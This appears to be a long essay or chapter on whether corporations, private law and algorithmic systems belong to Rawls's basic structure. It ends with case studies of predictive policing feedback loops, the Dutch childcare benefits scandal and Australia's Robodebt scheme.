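Workers in the warehouse are adults who signed a contract and can resign, so the case for including the warehouse in the basic structure is weaker than the case for including the family. Singer (2015), in *There Is No Rawlsian Theory of Corporate Governance*, argues that the corporation is not part of the basic structure. According to Welch and Ly (2017), his argument depends on Rawls's distinction between political institutions and associations, which Rawls drew partly to protect people's freedom to choose and to associate. Singer still thinks that the ownership and control of companies, and their power over employees, matter greatly for justice, so he treats Rawls's inability to address such questions as a weakness of the theory.

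Blanc replied in *Are Rawlsian Considerations of Corporate Governance Illiberal?* (2016) that employees' ability to leave does not settle whether corporate governance belongs to the basic structure. The objection is strong because most people can leave a particular employer but cannot do without one. If every warehouse within reach can dismiss staff on a week's notice, Ana does not escape the rule by changing jobs.

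In their earlier article, Blanc and Al-Amoudi proposed that a rule or practice belongs to the basic structure if it has a "systemic influence" on the distribution of primary goods. It has this influence if it changes what people can expect in a social position they did not enter voluntarily. Any such position counts for basic rights and free choice of occupation, but only the worst-off position counts for income, powers and the bases of self-respect. A firm's procedure for dismissing top executives therefore fails the test, while its procedure for dismissing low-paid workers may pass.

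Whether a company's dismissal rule belongs to the basic structure depends on the welfare state. Suppose Ana earns $2,400 a month and loses her job. If unemployment insurance replaces 80 percent of her wage, the dismissal costs her $480 a month. If it replaces 30 percent, she loses $1,680, and the same rule has a far greater effect on her life. Blanc and Al-Amoudi think Rawls could ignore most company rules because he assumed a strong welfare state. They argue that Western welfare states have declined since the mid-1970s, so some of those rules now belong to the basic structure. Like Cohen, they include informal practices, but they want legislatures to correct the unfair effects rather than relying on individuals to choose more justly.

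Most business decisions, such as where to build a factory, would still fall outside the structure. It is also unclear how much company rules can help workers. Blanc and Al-Amoudi cite Maitland's argument that shareholders will offset the cost of better job security by lowering wages or investing elsewhere, so employees gain nothing in the long run. Beck replied that this holds for a rule covering a small part of the economy but may not hold for one covering a large part. If Beck is right, we should look at dismissal rules across a whole industry rather than at one warehouse's handbook.

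The proposal has the odd consequence that a legislature can move a company's dismissal procedure into the basic structure by cutting unemployment benefits, even though the company has changed nothing. This seems acceptable if membership only determines what the law should regulate, but it would be harder to accept if it meant that the managers had begun to act unjustly.

*Justice and the social ontology of the corporation* also favors including corporations. It uses John Searle's philosophy of institutions to argue that Rawls's basic structure already contains an institutional setting that has to take corporations into account.

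Brian Berkey thinks the dispute puts too much weight on whether an institution belongs to the basic structure. In *Rawlsian Institutionalism and Business Ethics* (2020), he argues that we care about what corporations do because it affects people's economic and social conditions, and that this reason still applies when a corporation falls outside the structure. If he is right, the warehouse could have duties of justice to its workers even if Singer has classified it correctly.

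In *Against Rawlsian Institutionalism about Justice* (2016), Berkey had already argued against the broader view that principles of justice apply only to institutions. In an interview for the Blog of the APA's *Early Career Research Spotlight* (2019), he compared donating to a political campaign that would make institutions much less unjust if it succeeded, but is almost certain to fail, with donating to an organization that reliably improves the lives of people who are unjustly disadvantaged. He said that the second donation intuitively does more for justice, so he sees no principled reason why people could never have a duty of justice to make that kind of donation.

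A Rawlsian could call the second donation an act of charity or mutual aid. The label matters because people can usually demand what justice requires but can only hope for charity. Berkey's example does make it hard to believe that people can fulfil all their duties of justice through institutions. However, it doesn't show how much the warehouse owes its workers. The difference principle can't easily settle that either, since no single firm knows or controls how the least advantaged fare overall.

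### The parallel dispute over private law

Legal scholars disagree about whether private law belongs to the basic structure. Private law covers property, contracts and torts (wrongs, such as careless injuries, for which the victim can claim compensation). Rawls gave each side some support. His list of basic institutions includes property law, but his institutional division of labor separates contract law from taxation. On a narrow reading, his two principles of justice do not apply to private law, and redistribution is left to taxes and benefits.

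Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kordana (2022) reject that reading. They take the structure to include the political and legal institutions that materially affect citizens' life prospects, and property and contract law plainly do so. *Taxation, the Private Law, and Distributive Justice* gives a further reason. If property rights come from institutions, as Rawls held, there are no holdings for private law to protect before taxation begins. Lawmakers design property rules and tax rules together, so Rawlsians have no principled reason to judge only the tax rules by their distributive effects. Nozick would deny that property rights come from institutions.

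Torts are the difficult case. Suppose a cyclist with a low income carelessly knocks down a well-paid dentist and breaks her wrist. Most people would say that he owes her compensation because he injured her, regardless of how this affects the distribution of income. A court that applied the difference principle to the case might excuse him from paying. Freeman applies the principle to much of property and contract law, but not to all of tort law. He would use it mainly for economic torts, and only in economies that do not already satisfy the principle. He also notes that Rawls had reservations about courts interpreting and enforcing the principle at all.

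The case of the cyclist is less of a problem if the principles apply to the system as a whole, as Hodgson holds. A legislature can keep the rule that careless people pay for the injuries they cause, and use public insurance or benefits to protect people the rule would ruin. Private law then belongs to the basic structure, but the judge does not need to apply the difference principle to decide what the cyclist owes. The right mix of redistribution through property and contract rules and redistribution through taxes is the one that leaves the least advantaged best off once people have adjusted their behavior to it.

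## Whether algorithmic systems are part of the basic structure

It is fairly easy to see how property law and tax law fit together, because legislatures write both. It is less obvious where the software that flagged Ana's benefit claim belongs. A public agency uses it, but a private contractor may have built it, and similar software ranks job applicants and web pages. Rawls said little about technology, which *A Theory of Justice* mentions only three times (Gabriel, 2022). In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Iason Gabriel, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, argues that some uses of AI now fall under Rawls's principles because of what they do inside society's main institutions. Later writers on the question usually start from his argument.

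### Gabriel's argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The basic structure consists of systems in which people and technology work together.
2. AI now shapes how some of these systems work, including how they divide benefits and burdens.
3. Principles of distributive justice apply to practices that background justice depends on and that profoundly affect people's life chances.
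4. Some uses of AI, for example in welfare, credit and insurance, meet both conditions.
5. Principles of distributive justice therefore apply to those uses of AI.

The first premise, that institutions combine people and technology, is hard to deny, since benefits offices used forms and filing cabinets long before they had computers. But a tennis club that takes bookings online also combines the two, so the premise cannot show that any particular system matters for justice. It only removes a reason for ignoring technology, the idea that institutions are purely human arrangements and that their tools are not part of them.

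AI can change what an institution does, as Gabriel's second premise requires. Suppose an agency receives 20,000 claims a year and has enough staff to check 500. If it picks them at random, a claimant has a 2.5 percent chance of a check each year, and about a 22 percent chance of at least one in ten years. If software picks the 500 highest scores instead, and Ana's record keeps her among them, she faces a check every year. The law, the budget and the number of checks are unchanged, but the burden now falls on the same few hundred people. Gabriel cites the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who described how agencies can create a feedback loop by collecting more data on marginalized people who claim benefits and then using it to single them out for more scrutiny.

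However, something can shape an institution without being part of it. *What do we teach to engineering students* (2024), a paper on engineering ethics, counts technology as part of the basic structure because it shapes markets, laws and the family, but the same reasoning would include a long drought. The agency's software has a better claim because officials use it to do the agency's own work.

### Do these uses meet Rawls's conditions?

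Gabriel says AI systems now do much to determine how individual choices add up to collective outcomes. They evaluate people based on past choices and then widen or narrow the options open to them. He concludes that background justice increasingly depends on these systems, and gives social services, credit and insurance as examples.

A benefits system is one of the institutions that correct the drift toward inequality, because it supports people who would otherwise have to take any job on any terms. Credit scoring is more often a cause of that drift. Gabriel quotes the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who observed that when a scoring system labels a borrower a risk and raises the price of his loan, it makes him more likely to default. This is a strong reason to regulate credit scoring, but it does not make the scoring software part of the basic structure, just as the case for taxing Wilt Chamberlain's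 earnings does not make ticket sales part of it.

Gabriel could reply that people now need credit to get a home or a car, so a society with unfair lending lacks fair background conditions. This seems right about lending as a whole, but it doesn't show that one bank's software belongs to the basic structure.

As evidence that algorithmic systems have profound effects, Gabriel quotes the legal scholar Rashida Richardson's list of decisions they now make, including who loses food subsidies and how much healthcare people can claim. Some of these effects come from the rules and would occur without the software. If a statute ends a benefit after six months and the software only counts the days, the harm comes from the statute. A fraud score has a larger effect of its own, because no statute defines which claimants look suspicious, so whoever chose the score's target and data made that decision.

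### From the structure to a single system

Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion can be more or less demanding. Gabriel draws a demanding version from the difference principle: when an AI system becomes part of a key social practice, he thinks we should ask whether it does as much as it can for the least advantaged member of that system. But Rawls defined the least advantaged by their position in society as a whole. The poorest applicant for a car loan is probably not among them, since people with very little money do not apply for car loans. A structure can also be just without each part helping the least advantaged on its own.

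The premises support a weaker conclusion, that a society can't tell whether its institutions are just without looking at how their software works. Even if a legislature passes just laws on benefits, the benefits system could still be unjust because of how its software works.

In *Justice and AI Fairness*, Neomal Silva (2025) criticizes a proposal by Flavia Barsotti and Rüya Gökhan Koçer to correct algorithmic bias with a rule drawn from Rawls. He calls it "too big a jump" to go straight from Rawls's principles for the basic structure to limits on an algorithm's outputs. He credits Gabriel with arguing that AI belongs to the basic structure, which others assume. He also thinks Rawls's theory is the wrong tool for single cases of racist or sexist output, because it assesses only whether a society as a whole realizes the two principles, and he prefers Iris Marion Young's account of power between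 social groups. This objection seems fair for a single case, such as a photo app that mislabels a Black user, but it is less convincing for a system that sorts every claimant in a country.

*Measuring the right thing* (2025), a paper on choosing fairness measures for AI, grants that Rawls was writing about the institutions of a liberal democracy but holds that his ideas apply more widely. A hospital might be right to judge its triage software by how the worst-off patients fare, but it would need its own reasons for doing so, because Rawls's reasons concerned institutions that people enter at birth and cannot leave.

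An essay from the Prindle Institute (2026) uses the same restriction for the opposite purpose. It starts from Rawls's focus on the basic structure and suggests that some unfairness may always be built into algorithms because of how they work. The restriction alone can't establish this, because it limits where Rawls's two principles apply directly, and a system to which they don't directly apply may still be fair or unfair by another standard.

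In "On the Site of Predictive Justice," published in *Nous*, Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and his student Jake Stone argue that a model can deserve moral criticism for performing differently for systematically disadvantaged groups, regardless of its downstream effects, according to an announcement from Lazar's research group, MINT Lab. If they are right, critics can fault a model without showing that it belongs to the basic structure.

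### Three claims about membership

People who say that AI is part of the basic structure could mean that an algorithmic system is itself an institution, or that it is a working part of one. Or they may mean only that it must not undermine just institutions, a requirement that also applies to many things outside the structure.

Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, defines an institution as a set of roles that people hold in relation to one another, with norms that fix what each role involves. A fraud score has no roles of its own, since claimants and officials hold theirs in the agency. A national system of credit scoring comes closer to being an institution, because it has rules that connect borrowers, lenders and scoring companies. In a reply to Lazar, Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, observes that a person can build up credit only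 because a social practice makes it possible. Credit cards were common in the United States from the 1950s, but women could not have credit in their own names until 1974. Nobody had to threaten them with punishment, because the option did not exist for them.

A more modest claim is that a system is a working part of an institution, as rules of evidence are part of a court. Principles of justice then apply to the institution, and to the software as part of how the institution works. An agency couldn't excuse an unjust fraud score by saying that a contractor designed it, or escape the principles by having clerks apply the same criteria by hand instead.

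Gabriel illustrates the remaining claim with Rawls's view of the media. Rawls left the media out of the basic structure, but he still thought a just society must organize them so that citizens keep the fair value of their political liberties. Media outlets may publish what they like within laws that limit, for instance, how much airtime or space a rich candidate can buy.

The table shows what each claim would mean for three kinds of system.

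| Claim | Benefits score | Hiring tool | Search engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is itself an institution | Unlikely, because it has no roles or rules apart from the agency's | Possible if most employers in a region use the same tool, whose maker would then help set the terms of access to work | Possible, in which case its ranking rules would need a public justification |
| It is a working part of an institution | Yes, so the principles reach its target and threshold through the agency | Yes, but this matters only if the employer or the labor market belongs to the basic structure | Only in special uses, such as an official search page for public benefits |
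| It is outside, but must not undermine just institutions | Implausible while the agency uses it to decide whose payments stop | The employer may rank applicants as it likes within equal-opportunity law | The company may rank pages as it likes within laws that protect, for example, fair elections |

The benefits score is the easiest case because the agency is plainly part of the basic structure. The hiring tool is harder because it is disputed whether corporations are part of the structure. If Singer is right that firms are outside it, then a tool that is a working part of a firm is outside too. But the tool could also belong to the structure as part of the labor market, since Rawls listed competitive markets among the major institutions. One employer's software is no more a part of the labor market's structure than one manager's taste in applicants. A tool that nearly every employer uses,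 however, works much like a rule of the market, because an applicant whom it ranks low cannot avoid it by applying elsewhere.

### Search and recommendation systems

Gabriel called the case for extending Rawls's principles of justice to search engines and systems that recommend videos, news or products "somewhat inconclusive". He thought these systems probably met the condition of profound effect, because search engines influence what people believe and recommendation systems may shape their desires and even their character. He was less sure about background justice, because search rankings may do little to protect or destroy people's ability to give meaningful consent.

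This hesitation suggests that Gabriel requires both conditions, since search engines would already qualify if a profound effect were enough. He is right to require both, because a profound effect alone would make an inspiring teacher part of the basic structure. But his argument therefore covers less of the AI that people use every day than its opening claims imply.

Search engines could damage background justice through their effect on elections. If one company decides what most voters read about the candidates, equally motivated citizens may no longer have a similar chance of influencing policy. But Rawls addressed the same danger in the media without making newspapers part of the basic structure, so the danger is a reason to regulate search engines and not clearly a reason to count them as part of that structure.

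*The Right to AI* (2025) proposes treating AI as societal infrastructure, like utilities or schools, because it increasingly controls access to finance, public services and jobs. The comparison is useful for asking who gets to use a system, but it offers little guidance on what a search engine should do, because a search engine has to rank some pages above others, while an electricity company can supply every house on the same terms.

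In a second lecture, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lazar gives two reasons, neither dependent on membership, for treating this ranking as a matter of justice. The first is that online platforms distribute attention, which is scarce now that publishing costs almost nothing. The second is that public communication is a cooperative practice whose benefits and burdens can fall unfairly. The second reason is stronger, because restaurant tables are scarce too, and nobody thinks that allocating them requires a theory of justice.

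Some complaints about these systems concern how they portray people rather than how they distribute goods. For example, an image search for "cleaner" might show only women of one ethnic group. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) sets out Young's objection that respect is a relationship between people, not a stock of goods to divide, and uses the philosopher Nancy Fraser's theory to combine questions of distribution and recognition. Rawls's social bases of self-respect are relevant here, but they are features of institutions, so he could apply them to the image search only by first showing that it belongs to an institution or affects one.

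### Whether technology companies should answer for justice

In *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems* (2025), Salla Westerstrand, an information systems researcher at the University of Turku in Finland, focuses on the companies that provide algorithmic systems. She argues that these companies should carry the responsibilities of basic institutions because their products profoundly affect people who often have no alternative, and the companies decide how those products work.

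One of Westerstrand's examples is COMPAS, software that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it was more likely to overestimate the risk for Black defendants and to underestimate it for white ones. Northpointe, the company that made it, answered that it measured fairness differently. Westerstrand points out that a company had decided what fairness meant in a courtroom, and that neither the judge nor the defendant could see the grounds for a recommendation. Her complaint is serious, but the natural remedy is for the courts or the legislature to choose the measure of fairness, which would not require Northpointe to become a basic institution.

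That remedy reflects the main objection to Westerstrand's view, which is that regulating the companies is enough. Singer takes this position on corporations generally. Westerstrand replies that the power to regulate can't define the basic structure, because Rawls included the family, which passes no laws. She also argues that regulation has not worked well. Companies and governments have deployed systems that violate basic liberties despite human rights law. Regulators struggle with products that combine parts from many suppliers and whose effects become clear only after release. The companies also lobby, as they did while the European Union was drafting its AI Act.

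The lobbying makes her conclusion harder to accept. A company that spends money to weaken a law is unlikely to follow a stricter principle voluntarily. Westerstrand answers that justice and profit conflict less than people think, and cites a 2024 Deloitte survey in which 89 percent of senior executives agreed that their organizations' ethical frameworks and governance structures encouraged innovation. But executives' praise for their own frameworks is weak evidence that their companies would keep them if doing so reduced profits.

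Westerstrand's account has a further difficulty. She criticizes AI companies for consulting the public about their systems while keeping the power to decide whom to consult and whether to listen. If she is right, telling the same companies to pursue justice would not reduce their control over the public. Public control does not guarantee justice either. A tax authority is clearly part of the basic structure, yet, as Westerstrand notes, the Dutch one used a biased algorithm that falsely accused families of childcare benefit fraud.

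Westerstrand's view is stronger when it rests on what platforms can learn about their effects, a point she does not press. Rawls let the shopkeeper ignore the distribution of wealth partly because she could not know how her sales affected it. A platform with hundreds of millions of users can test a change on some of them and measure the results before releasing it to everyone. It still knows little about its users' wages or rents, but ignorance is a weaker excuse for the platform than for the shopkeeper. This supports giving large companies some duties beyond obeying the law. It is hard to say which companies because, as Westerstrand concedes, there is no metric for a "profound" impact.

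Institutions inside the basic structure need regulation too, as Westerstrand says, so a technology company could belong to the structure and still be regulated. If it did belong, the main consequence would be that lawmakers should judge the rules for it by Rawls's principles.

### Asking how power can be justified

Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, leave open whether AI is part of the structure. They distinguish two ways to develop a theory of justice for AI. One applies existing theories, for example by extending the duty of courts and agencies to explain their decisions. The other treats AI as a new subject of justice, alongside the tax system and the family, because AI changes the structure of society.

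Himmelreich and Lim's main example suggests that existing theories can explain a good deal. Hospitals used an algorithm to find patients who needed extra care, and it selected too few Black patients. It predicted medical spending accurately for both Black and white patients, but the American healthcare system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so low spending did not mean low need. No new theory is needed to explain what is wrong with that. Himmelreich and Lim also point out that large technology companies influence people's prospects whether or not AI belongs to the basic structure, so they reject the idea that states alone are responsible for correcting injustice.

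Lazar thinks some AI creates relationships that existing political philosophy doesn't readily explain. He is interested in what he calls algorithmic intermediaries, the systems through which people deal with one another, such as social media, search engines, online marketplaces and the software that monitors warehouse workers. An intermediary determines which dealings are possible, whereas laws mostly limit dealings that would happen without them. The owner of an intermediary can also quickly change which dealings it allows. Lazar's example is Mark Zuckerberg's decision to change Facebook's news feed so that it spread less polarizing political content. Social structures such as languages and customs have comparable reach, but no one person can revise them.

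Lazar therefore asks what would justify this power, and answers that its holders must use it for good ends, follow proper procedures and have the right to hold it. He thinks that only democratic authorization by the people subject to the power can give anyone that right. He says that Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about removing posts, often reaches reasonable decisions by careful procedures but has no authority to govern because Facebook created it unilaterally.

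He tests the idea on an imaginary online world called Pre-Emptopolis, where software makes every forbidden act impossible. Users can't steal or commit assault, so the designers don't need laws or punishments. We would still want to know what gave the designers the right to decide which acts to prevent. The example counts against limiting the basic structure to institutions that use legal coercion, since users live entirely under the designers' rules without being coerced.

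Lazar excludes from his account the software that helps judges decide on bail, helps agencies allocate welfare or flags children at risk of abuse, because it informs officials and does not connect people with one another. These are among Gabriel's clearest cases, while the search engines that Gabriel doubted are among Lazar's main ones. The two approaches therefore conflict less than they seem to. Most people would accept that a benefits agency has a right to run the benefits system, so the harder question about the scores it uses to detect fraud is how they distribute burdens, which Rawls's principles help to answer. With a search engine, even a perfectly fair ranking would not explain why its owner should be the one to choose it.

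Jørgensen thinks Lazar should have started with the people under this power instead of those who hold it. Institutions can leave a group exploited or powerless when many people's actions combine and no particular agent governs. Ana may be in this position. If the bank turns her down because of a missed payment, and she missed it because the agency stopped her benefit, nobody decided that a fraud flag should leave her without a car. Asking who had the right to decide this therefore gets no answer. Rawls's concept of a basic structure suits her case better, since it applies to the combined effect of institutions even when each has acted within its rights.

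## Algorithms in policing and welfare benefits

The police and the benefits agency are more plausibly part of the basic structure than Ana's bank or the employer that ranked her 212th, because they exercise the state's powers to coerce and support people. If software is a working part of any basic institution, it is a working part of these. It is harder to tell how much of the injustice in such cases comes from the software and how much from the laws and officials around it.

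### Feedback in predictive policing

Police departments use predictive policing software to decide where to send patrols, based on records of past crime. In a hypothetical city, two districts, East and West, have equal amounts of crime, but the police start with 11 records from East and 10 from West. Each day their only patrol goes to the district with more records, finds one crime there and records it. Nobody records the crimes in the other district. On the first day the patrol goes to East, which then has 12 records, so the patrol goes back the next day. After 100 days East has 111 records and West still has 10, and a newcomer reading them would think that East has about eleven times as much crime.

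Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analyzed a milder rule, under which a district's chance of a patrol equals its share of the records. On the first day, East's chance is 11 in 21. If crime is equal in both districts, neither ends up with all the patrols. Their shares drift at first, because each new record changes them noticeably when the total is only 21, then settle at levels that depend on chance as the total grows. Starting from 11 and 10, there is about a one-in-three chance that East's share settles below 42 percent or above 63 percent.

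Unequal crime rates make this worse. Suppose officers find a crime on 11 percent of their visits to East and 10 percent of their visits to West. Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols should be proportional to crime, which would give East about 52 percent of them. In their model, East's share instead approaches 100 percent, because a visit to East is slightly more likely than a visit to West to add a record, and each added record makes another visit to East more likely.

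Kristian Lum and William Isaac found similar feedback in a 2016 simulation. They tested PredPol, a program that police in Los Angeles and other cities then used. They ran it on data from Oakland, California, to see where it would send officers to look for drug crime, and compared its predictions with an estimate of drug use based on public health data. The program kept sending officers back to the same predominantly Black neighborhoods, according to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019).

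Ensign and colleagues reused these data. The Oakland area with the most crime records had 609, and a randomly chosen area had 7, a ratio of 87 to 1. The estimated number of drug incidents per day was 3.69 in the first area and 2.36 in the second, a ratio of less than 2 to 1. Ordinary policing and reporting produced this gap between records and estimated drug use, not PredPol, which was used in Oakland only in the simulation.

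Reports from residents weaken the feedback, because people can call the police from a district that has no patrol. In a comparison of the two Oakland areas with the most records, the first should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols. When the model used only crimes that officers discovered, it eventually sent every patrol there. If residents' reports count equally, the formula gives the first area about 60 percent. But this result assumes that people everywhere report crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues concede that considerable evidence contradicts this.

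They also propose a correction. If 90 percent of patrols go to East, the program should ignore 90 percent of the crimes that officers find there and 10 percent of those they find in West. In simulations of PredPol with this correction, patrols stayed near the right share. Without it, the share varied widely between runs.

None of these simulations measured what officers did on real streets. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of that person, but the ban does not cover software that scores places.

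Even a perfect correction to the records would only send patrols where the crime is. Officers who stopped Ana without grounds would still violate her basic liberties, and the correction wouldn't change a drug law or a policy of stopping people in the street. The same feedback loop could also arise without a computer, if a commander sent officers wherever the pins on a wall map clustered. But the commander might notice that nobody had been to West for a month, whereas the program would send the patrol to East every day unless someone had built in a correction.

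### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays a benefit that covers part of parents' childcare costs. From 2013 the office used software to give applications a risk score, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that one factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. This design fault made foreign parents more likely to be checked, regardless of what they had put in their claims.

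The score helped determine whose file an official opened, but it did not establish fraud. Officials then applied a very harsh rule. According to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Between 2004 and 2019, it stopped parents' benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes over minor mistakes. Suppose a mother had received €12,000 and could not document €300 of her own contribution. She owed the full €12,000, whereas a proportionate rule might have required her to repay only €300. The earliest cases predate the risk score by nine years, so the software can't have caused them.

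*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, found that the tax office's practice violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. According to the Associated Press, the inquiry also found that "an administrative error without malicious intent" could set off a fraud investigation.

Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple who had to repay €1,500 a month, more than the wife earned. When they fell behind, fines rose from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two young daughters into care. Dutch News reported that more than 1,600 children were removed from affected families in one article and 3,104 in another. Neither figure shows how many of them would have stayed at home if their parents had kept the benefit.

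The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Parliament then set up a second inquiry into its causes, which held 40 hearings and published the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), or "Blind to People and Law". According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024), the inquiry concluded that the cabinet and parliament had failed the public, the tax office had acted unlawfully, and the courts had offered no protection.

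NL Times' *20000 parents wrongly compensated victims benefits scandal sources say* (2026) reports a finding by the newspaper NRC that about 20,000 parents received compensation to which they were not entitled. The government had assumed that its records of letters to parents were incomplete, so it believed parents who said they had received no letter. The ministry did not explicitly deny the finding, but said it could not reach a firm conclusion without reassessing every file. If NRC is right, a generous rule led to thousands of similar errors without the use of a risk score.

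### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in July 2016, compared records rather than making predictions. It checked the income that people had reported to the benefits agency, Centrelink, against their income in tax records (Whiteford, 2021, *Debt by design*). Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax records gave only a total for the year. If the reported income did not match the tax records and the person supplied no further evidence, the program divided the year's total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

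Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims a benefit for the other half, when she earns nothing. Under a simplified income test, the benefit is $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. She correctly reports no income while she claims, and receives the full $600. But the program averages her $26,000 over the whole year, which gives $1,000 a fortnight and would have reduced her benefit by $425. Over the 13 fortnights she claimed, it calculates an overpayment of $5,525, although she owes nothing.

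The division was correct, but it assumed steady pay, which was false for anyone whose pay varied. In 2018, about half of Australia's casual workers had varying pay. Averaging played some part in nearly 70 percent of the debts. In one Federal Court case, Centrelink had claimed a little over $3,200 from a former student and taken her tax refund of about $1,700. After she sued, it obtained her pay records from her employers and reduced the debt to $1.48.

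Carney (2026) reports in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. It was illegal because it used average income instead of actual income, made recipients disprove their debts, and raised debts without adequate evidence. As a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, Carney ruled in five cases in 2017 that Centrelink could not enforce a debt based only on annual income. The government did not renew his membership that September, and the scheme went on until the Federal Court ruled against it in November 2019.

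The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, one had intentionally misled officials preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC did not refer either for prosecution, because it lacked enough admissible evidence. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $475 million in compensation. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, standard payments are expected to end in March 2027, while people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. Carney puts the total cost at $2.4 billion.

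### Whether these systems belong to the basic structure

The table applies the four tests of membership to each system, taking the software together with the institution that uses it.

| Test | Patrol software | Dutch benefit checks | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal coercion | In, because it directs officers who can stop and arrest people | In, because the tax office can enforce repayment | In, because the state could take a debt out of a tax refund |
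| Profound effect on life prospects | In, where patrols lead to repeated stops or arrests | In, because families lost benefits, savings and homes | In for large debts, less clearly for small ones |
| Necessity for background justice | Policing is necessary, but this way of assigning patrols is not | In, because the benefit helps parents take paid work | In, because income support lets people refuse bad terms |
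| Controlling influence over people's aims | In for residents who can't afford to move | In for parents who can't work without childcare | In for people with no other income |

The necessity test does not fit these practices well. A just society needs income support, but it does not need to average people's pay or score them by nationality. The practices count as part of the basic structure because they were how a necessary institution operated.

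The coercion test fits many of Robodebt's victims better than the controlling influence test does. Whiteford reports that 52 percent of the reviews that ended in a debt involved people who no longer received any benefit. Centrelink had little control over the plans of someone who had left benefits for a job, but it could still send a debt collector to recover the money it claimed.

*From fair predictions to just decisions* (2022) would instead place such decisions under what the social theorist Jon Elster called local justice, which concerns how relatively autonomous organizations share out goods among candidates. It distinguishes local justice from the design of the basic structure. Its examples include bank loans, probation and places in job programs. In each, an institution has a fixed number to give out, such as ten loans for a hundred applicants, and must choose who gets one. The article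 says such decisions "clearly" belong to local justice.

Police patrols partly fit the idea of local justice, since a department has only so many officers. Robodebt does not fit it at all. The law entitled everyone who met the conditions to a payment, and one person's benefit did not use up another's, so Centrelink was not choosing among candidates for a scarce good. It was also carrying out a measure from the national budget, so it was not autonomous in the relevant sense. Local justice is a poor guide to an agency that decides whether people have met their legal obligations, though it may suit a hospital that ranks patients for a transplant.

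### What the software added

Anton van den Hengel, director of Adelaide's Centre for Augmented Reasoning, denied that Robodebt was a failure of artificial intelligence, saying that it involved no AI, only "ordinary human decision-making applied at scale" (Centre for Augmented Reasoning, 2023). He was right that better software would not have made the debts lawful, because the government had adopted a method that the Social Security Act did not allow. Officials kept using it after tribunal members had rejected it.

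The government had matched benefit records with tax data since 1991, but officers used to examine each mismatch before deciding whether someone owed anything. In 2015–16 the department made 20,000 such interventions, and the next year it made nearly 800,000. At the earlier rate, raising 794,000 debts would have taken almost 40 years, even if every intervention had ended in one. Any official could have divided a salary by 26 by hand, so the wrong did not depend on the software. But it is very unlikely that a government seeking $1.7 billion in savings would have paid enough officials to do it on that scale.

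Speed made the error harder to stop. In early 2017 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week, but the courts did not rule on the method until November 2019. The program also left no room for judgment. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of it as "extremely rigid", unable to go beyond a set of defined actions. Someone looking at the woman's file might have asked whether she had really earned the same amount every fortnight of the year, but the program had no step for asking this.

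A rule that treats everyone alike can still burden some groups more than others. Recipients of Youth Allowance, a payment for students and young jobseekers, accounted for 12.7 percent of people on benefits but 28 percent of the reviews that ended in a debt. A likely reason is that young people more often have irregular work and claim for only part of the year. In Rawls's terms, the scheme took income from people who had little and weakened the social bases of their self-respect by treating them as cheats.

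In the Dutch case, the software contributed less to the harm. It made some parents more likely to be checked because of their nationality, which is a serious wrong, and repeated checks can concentrate a burden on the same families even if each check is reasonable. But the law and the tax office's practice turned a small mistake into a debt of tens of thousands of euros. If the tax office had picked files at random and kept the same repayment rule, different parents would have been ruined. If it had kept the software's risk score but reclaimed only the overpaid money, foreign parents would still have had grounds to complain of discrimination, but far fewer families would have lost their homes.

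### The case for automation

Human officials are not reliably fair either. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that a Colombian seeking asylum in Miami had a 5 percent chance of success before one immigration judge and an 88 percent chance before another in the same building. A fixed scoring program gives two identical files the same score, whoever is on duty. It also leaves less room for favoritism and bribery. Designers can try to remove bias from the program, as Amsterdam did with its welfare model.

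Rawls called this kind of consistency formal justice. He thought it was often better to apply even unjust rules consistently, because people then know what to expect and can protect themselves. Robodebt was consistent but did not give people that protection. It covered income from as far back as 2010, and the government kept its method secret, so a student who threw away her payslips in 2012 could not have known that she would need them.

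Rawls's basic liberties also include the rule of law, which Gabriel applies to algorithms. He cites the philosopher Tommie Shelby's point that equal liberty rules out institutions whose officials apply the rules with racial prejudice. He adds that a biased program may be worse than a biased official, since it had the potential to do better. That reason seems weak, because a parent whom the tax office singles out for her nationality has much the same complaint whether a clerk or a program did it. A better reason for concern is that a program can affect far more files than one prejudiced clerk handles.

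Uniform errors do have the advantage of being easier to trace. Once the Federal Court rejected averaging in the former student's case, the government knew which other debts were suspect and agreed to refund $721 million to 373,000 people. If hundreds of officials had misjudged those files, each for different reasons, most of the victims would have needed their own appeals.

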